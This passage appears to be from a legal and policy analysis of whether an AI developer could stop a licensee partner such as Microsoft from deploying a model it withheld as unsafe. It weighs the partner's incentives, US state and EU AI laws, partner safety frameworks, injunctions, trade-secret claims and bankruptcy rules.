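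Microsoft would risk far more than it stood to gain by defying OpenAI. Its stake in the company was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. If M brought Microsoft an extra $100 million of profit a week for seven weeks before customers moved to something better, a fall of about half a percent in the value of the stake would cancel out the gain. Even if M brought in $1 billion a week, a fall of about 5 percent would be enough, and a public fight over safety could easily cause one that large.

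Microsoft also needs OpenAI to remain a financially healthy customer. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog of future sales, according to an analyst quoted in The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. If Microsoft modified M and the new version did harm, Microsoft could not easily blame OpenAI, and the modification might have given Microsoft legal duties of its own.

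If OpenAI alone paused briefly, Microsoft would seem to have much stronger reasons not to develop the withheld model further than to do so. That could change if the partnership were already collapsing, because Microsoft would no longer expect to receive OpenAI's next model. It could also change if all developers paused for a long time, because there might be no next model to wait for.

### A right that Microsoft never uses

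Microsoft's rights could weaken a pause even if Microsoft never used M. Suppose OpenAI wants to withhold M for six months. Because Microsoft's licence would let it use M during that time, it could ask for something in return for promising not to, such as earlier delivery of the next model or a pause of only three months.

Microsoft has used its contractual rights as leverage before. According to The Decoder, it withheld approval for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 because it wanted the AGI clause removed. That October, it obtained rights to post-AGI models. But it could block the restructuring just by refusing to sign. Running a model that OpenAI had called unsafe would be much more drastic, and nobody has reported Microsoft threatening it, so applying the 2025 dispute to a pause is speculative.

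OpenAI could also refuse to offer anything and expect Microsoft to back down. Microsoft's threat to use M is useful only if OpenAI believes it, and OpenAI's managers could work out that Microsoft would probably lose more than it gained by carrying it out. They could also threaten to delay the next model, which Microsoft would find easier to believe.

This is a good answer when OpenAI pauses alone, but it is less convincing when OpenAI wants others to join. If OpenAI asked Google to pause too, Google would want to know that nobody would use or improve M in the meantime, and it might not trust OpenAI's guess about what Microsoft would do. Google could refuse even if Microsoft had no plans for M.

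Microsoft could largely remove that doubt by agreeing in writing not to serve M, modify it or train other models on it until the pause ended. It would lose very little by agreeing to this for a short pause, since it would probably have left M alone anyway. But it would give up something valuable in a long pause by every developer, so OpenAI would do better to ask for the agreement before the pause began.

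## Laws and safety policies that would bind the partner

The AI safety laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do not specifically forbid partners from releasing a model that its developer has withheld. Most of the duties in these laws fall on the company that trained the model, and the partners' own safety policies mainly cover models they built themselves. A developer that wanted to stop its partners would therefore depend heavily on its contracts with them.

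Suppose OpenAI trains a model, M, with 10²⁷ calculations, finds it dangerous and withholds it. Microsoft already has a copy of M, believes its licence covers it, and starts selling it unchanged in all four places.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a frontier developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and publish and follow a safety framework.

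Microsoft would be deploying M but didn't train it. SB 53 requires a report whenever "a frontier developer" deploys "a new frontier model", which, read literally, could be another company's model. Microsoft might therefore owe a report if it had trained some other frontier model. Google has almost certainly trained frontier models, so it might owe a report if it released a withheld Claude model. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 took about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold for a frontier model. Unless Microsoft has trained something much larger, it could sell M in California without publishing anything under SB 53, which is the clearest gap for a licensee.

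The literal reading might not hold even for Google. The definition refers to a model "with respect to which" the developer used enough computing power, which suggests that a company is a frontier developer only for models it trained. The bill's history supports this narrower reading. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes it as a measure for developers who use extraordinary amounts of computing power, and MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, contrasts it with laws aimed at businesses that use AI tools.

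SB 53 could impose more duties on OpenAI than on Microsoft. Under the statute, OpenAI may already have deployed M by giving Microsoft a copy to use, even though it withheld M from the public. The statute makes an exception for sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a copy delivered for launch day would probably not qualify. If M then caused a catastrophe, OpenAI would have to report it to the state within 15 days. The statute also bars frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could violate it by announcing that M was safely withheld while knowing that Microsoft was selling it.

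New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines frontier developers and deployment almost exactly as California does, but one provision might reach a licensee. That provision requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and the penalty for having no statement on file applies to "any person".

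Microsoft would have a good argument that the penalty doesn't apply to it, because the penalty concerns statements that the section requires, and the section requires them only from large frontier developers. The section also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. Even if the state won, Microsoft would owe $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and the statement itself mostly lists a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A new statement is due when a model changes owners, but a licence leaves the ownership with OpenAI. The state office in charge could try to clarify who has to file by writing further rules.

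The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act has the same "any person" penalty, but it doesn't require large developers to have a safety framework or a yearly independent audit until 2028. It doesn't count sharing a model mainly for research as deployment, so OpenAI could give Microsoft's researchers a copy with less legal risk in Illinois.

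None of the three states bans dangerous models outright. A large developer would break the law by releasing a model that its own framework ruled out, but the penalties are small. California caps them at $1 million per violation. New York's amended law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has the same limits as New York. If M earned Microsoft $100 million a week, $1 million would be less than two hours' profit. OpenAI also couldn't sue Microsoft under the New York or Illinois law, because both rule out private lawsuits.

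Ordinary liability law probably deters a partner more than the New York and Illinois laws do. Those laws leave other legal duties in place, so people harmed by M could still sue Microsoft for negligence, and OpenAI's warnings would be strong evidence that Microsoft knew the danger. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. But these lawsuits would mostly come after the harm.

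### The EU AI Act

In Europe, most duties for a general-purpose AI model fall on its provider, usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays (Bird & Bird, *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point (European Commission consultation paper, 2025). M might therefore be outside these rules while OpenAI kept it in the laboratory, and come under them when Microsoft began selling it.

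OpenAI could then be legally responsible for a release it had opposed. If it had supplied M to Microsoft inside the EU, it would be the provider. If it had supplied M in the United States, and Microsoft built it into Copilot and sold that product in Europe, OpenAI would normally still be the provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, the exception is when the developer has clearly excluded such use, in which case the partner becomes the provider.

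A developer could therefore protect itself by excluding European use in writing, preferably before delivering the weights. A public statement that it was withholding M might be enough, but Microsoft could reply that its licence already allowed it to sell M in Europe.

The EU presumes that a model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, so if Microsoft were M's provider, it would have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. It would also have to publish a summary of the training data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Microsoft might not know what was in the data unless OpenAI told it.

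It is harder to say who the provider would be if Microsoft sold M directly through Foundry. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give an example in which a developer uploads its model to another company's repository and remains the provider. But OpenAI would not have uploaded M, and the Commission might well treat Microsoft as the provider for putting M on the market against OpenAI's wishes. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice might have to decide.

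Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, order them to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them. The recall power is much closer to what a developer would want in a pause than anything in the state laws. The fines can also be much larger, up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover, or about $10 billion for Microsoft. However, if the Commission regarded OpenAI as the provider, it might direct the recall order to OpenAI, which would already want M off the market and couldn't reach Microsoft's copy. A European recall also wouldn't stop Microsoft from selling M elsewhere.

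### If the partner fine-tunes M first

Suppose Microsoft fine-tunes M with 10²¹ calculations before selling it. In Europe, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training's computing power, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A third of M's training is about 3.3 × 10²⁶ calculations, more than 300,000 times what Microsoft used.

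artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists a fixed threshold for models with systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵ calculations, and Microsoft would be far below that too. A reinforcement learning effort as large as the whole training of MAI-Thinking-1 would exceed the fixed threshold but not a third of M's training.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger here, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Microsoft could therefore make M considerably more dangerous without becoming its provider.

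Under California and New York law, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations to train the model. The fine-tuned M would still be a frontier model because its total includes the original training, but Microsoft would have done only a hundred-thousandth of the calculations needed to reach the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model. OpenAI would not have deployed this version, and Microsoft might not be a frontier developer, so possibly nobody would have to publish a report.

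Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently from California, as anyone who "trains" a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, which counts the original training together with later fine-tuning. The state's attorney general could argue that Microsoft had trained the modified M and that M's total computing power met the threshold. Microsoft would answer that it had used very little of that computing power itself. The state's argument is reasonable, but the rest of the law follows California's so closely that the legislature may not have intended the different wording to change the meaning.

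| Law | Who has the main duties | Partner releases M unchanged | Partner fine-tunes M first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Whoever trained the model | Probably no duty, unless the partner has trained another frontier model | Probably the same |
| New York RAISE Act | Whoever trained the model | As in California, with a possible $1,000 daily penalty | Probably the same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whoever trained the model | As in New York | The partner is arguably a frontier developer |
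| EU AI Act | The provider | Usually the developer; the partner if the developer clearly excluded use in the EU | The partner also becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of M's training compute |

### The partners' own safety policies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all published policies in 2025 for deciding when an advanced model is too dangerous to deploy. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework limited its main promise to models developed by Amazon, which left out Claude. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise covered the company's own models. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce, but how this applied to OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products was less clear. The companies revise these policies, so later versions may differ.

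All three policies were based on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and each company judged for itself whether a model had crossed one. A developer's refusal to release a model is not a capability threshold, so Microsoft could test M, decide that its own filters were good enough, and release M without breaking its policy. The joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI would be a stronger check, if it still operates.

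When a developer releases a model, a partner can rely on the developer's published safety assessment instead of repeating all the tests. The partner could hardly do that with a withheld model, because the assessment would be the reason for withholding it. Microsoft's reviewers would presumably want to know why OpenAI had reached a different conclusion, and some might refuse to approve M.

A partner could close this gap by adding to its safety policy a rule against deploying any model its developer had withheld for safety. If the partner was a large frontier developer, the state laws might make the rule enforceable, since such companies must follow their own frameworks. But the laws only require those frameworks to cover the company's own frontier models, so a court might not enforce a rule about someone else's. The partner could also drop the rule later, as long as it published the change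 and its reasons within 30 days.

### Taking the partner to court

If Microsoft used M in a way the licence didn't allow, OpenAI could sue for breach of contract. Damages would do little good, because they compensate for lost money and OpenAI might not have planned to sell M at all. OpenAI would mainly want an injunction, a court order for Microsoft to stop.

American courts can grant a temporary injunction within days, before a trial. OpenAI would have to show that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair. The judge would also consider the harm to Microsoft and the public interest. M's danger to the public would help OpenAI on the public interest, but OpenAI would also need to show harm to itself, such as losing control of its secrets. The biggest obstacle would probably be an unclear contract. A judge who couldn't tell whether "models" included unreleased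 ones might not think OpenAI was likely to win.

OpenAI could also claim that Microsoft had misused a trade secret. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, and weights very likely qualify. A company that receives a secret for one purpose and knowingly uses it for another can be liable even if it obtained the secret honestly. This claim would be most urgent if Microsoft gave customers M's weights, since nobody could make them secret again. If Microsoft sold only M's answers, the weights would stay secret, but OpenAI could still object that Microsoft was using them without permission.

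Copyright is a less reliable basis for a lawsuit. American copyright requires a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a machine cannot be a work's sole author. People choose a model's training data and methods, but a computer sets its billions of weights, so it is unsettled whether the weights have a human author. Copyright in the inference code is much more secure, at least where people wrote it, but Microsoft could write its own code.

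If the licence allows what Microsoft is doing, all of these claims would fail, because Microsoft would not be breaching the contract and OpenAI's permission would defeat the trade-secret and copyright claims. Without a valid claim, OpenAI couldn't get an injunction however dangerous M was. It could still try to persuade Microsoft, or withhold newer models if its contract allowed that.

Anthropic would be in a better position if Amazon kept selling a withdrawn Claude model after its right to sell had ended, because Anthropic could then use the same claims without first having to overcome a broad licence. If a contractual notice period were still running, Anthropic would probably have to wait for it to end.

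### If the developer becomes insolvent during a pause

A long pause could cut a developer's revenue while its computing bills continued. Insolvency seems unlikely for Anthropic, which has large cash reserves, but it would change who decides what happens to M.

American bankruptcy law lets an insolvent company reject contracts that both sides are still performing, which frees it from its remaining duties. In 1985, a federal appeals court held that when a licensor rejected a licence in this way, the licensee lost the right to use the technology. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If an insolvent owner of intellectual property rejects a licence, the licensee can now choose to keep its rights for the rest of the contract.

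If OpenAI went bankrupt while withholding M and rejected Microsoft's licence, section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code would let Microsoft keep whatever right to M it already had, probably through 2032. A licensee that keeps its rights this way must go on paying royalties, but Microsoft has owed none since April 2026. The uncertainty about copyright in weights would matter little, because the section also covers trade secrets. If the contract had promised Microsoft the weights, OpenAI would have to hand them over on written request.

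Section 365(n) preserves rights to technology only as it existed just before the bankruptcy began. If M was half trained at that point, Microsoft could keep any right it had to the half-trained model, but it couldn't make OpenAI finish the training. Microsoft would also have no right to updates, technical support or later models. If the licence had never covered unreleased models, section 365(n) would not extend it to M.

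The cloud companies would get less from section 365(n). It protects licences to intellectual property, and a right to resell access to Claude may not count as one. Amazon's licence to use Claude in its own services is more likely to count, but if it covered only models that Anthropic was offering, Amazon still couldn't use a model that Anthropic had withheld.

Bankruptcy could threaten a pause even without a licence. The insolvent developer's managers, or a trustee appointed to replace them, would have to protect its creditors' interests, and M might be one of its most valuable assets. They could try to sell M to a company that wanted to release it. If Microsoft had promised in writing to leave M alone during the pause, they could also offer to free Microsoft from that promise for a price, though the bankruptcy court would probably have to approve the deal.
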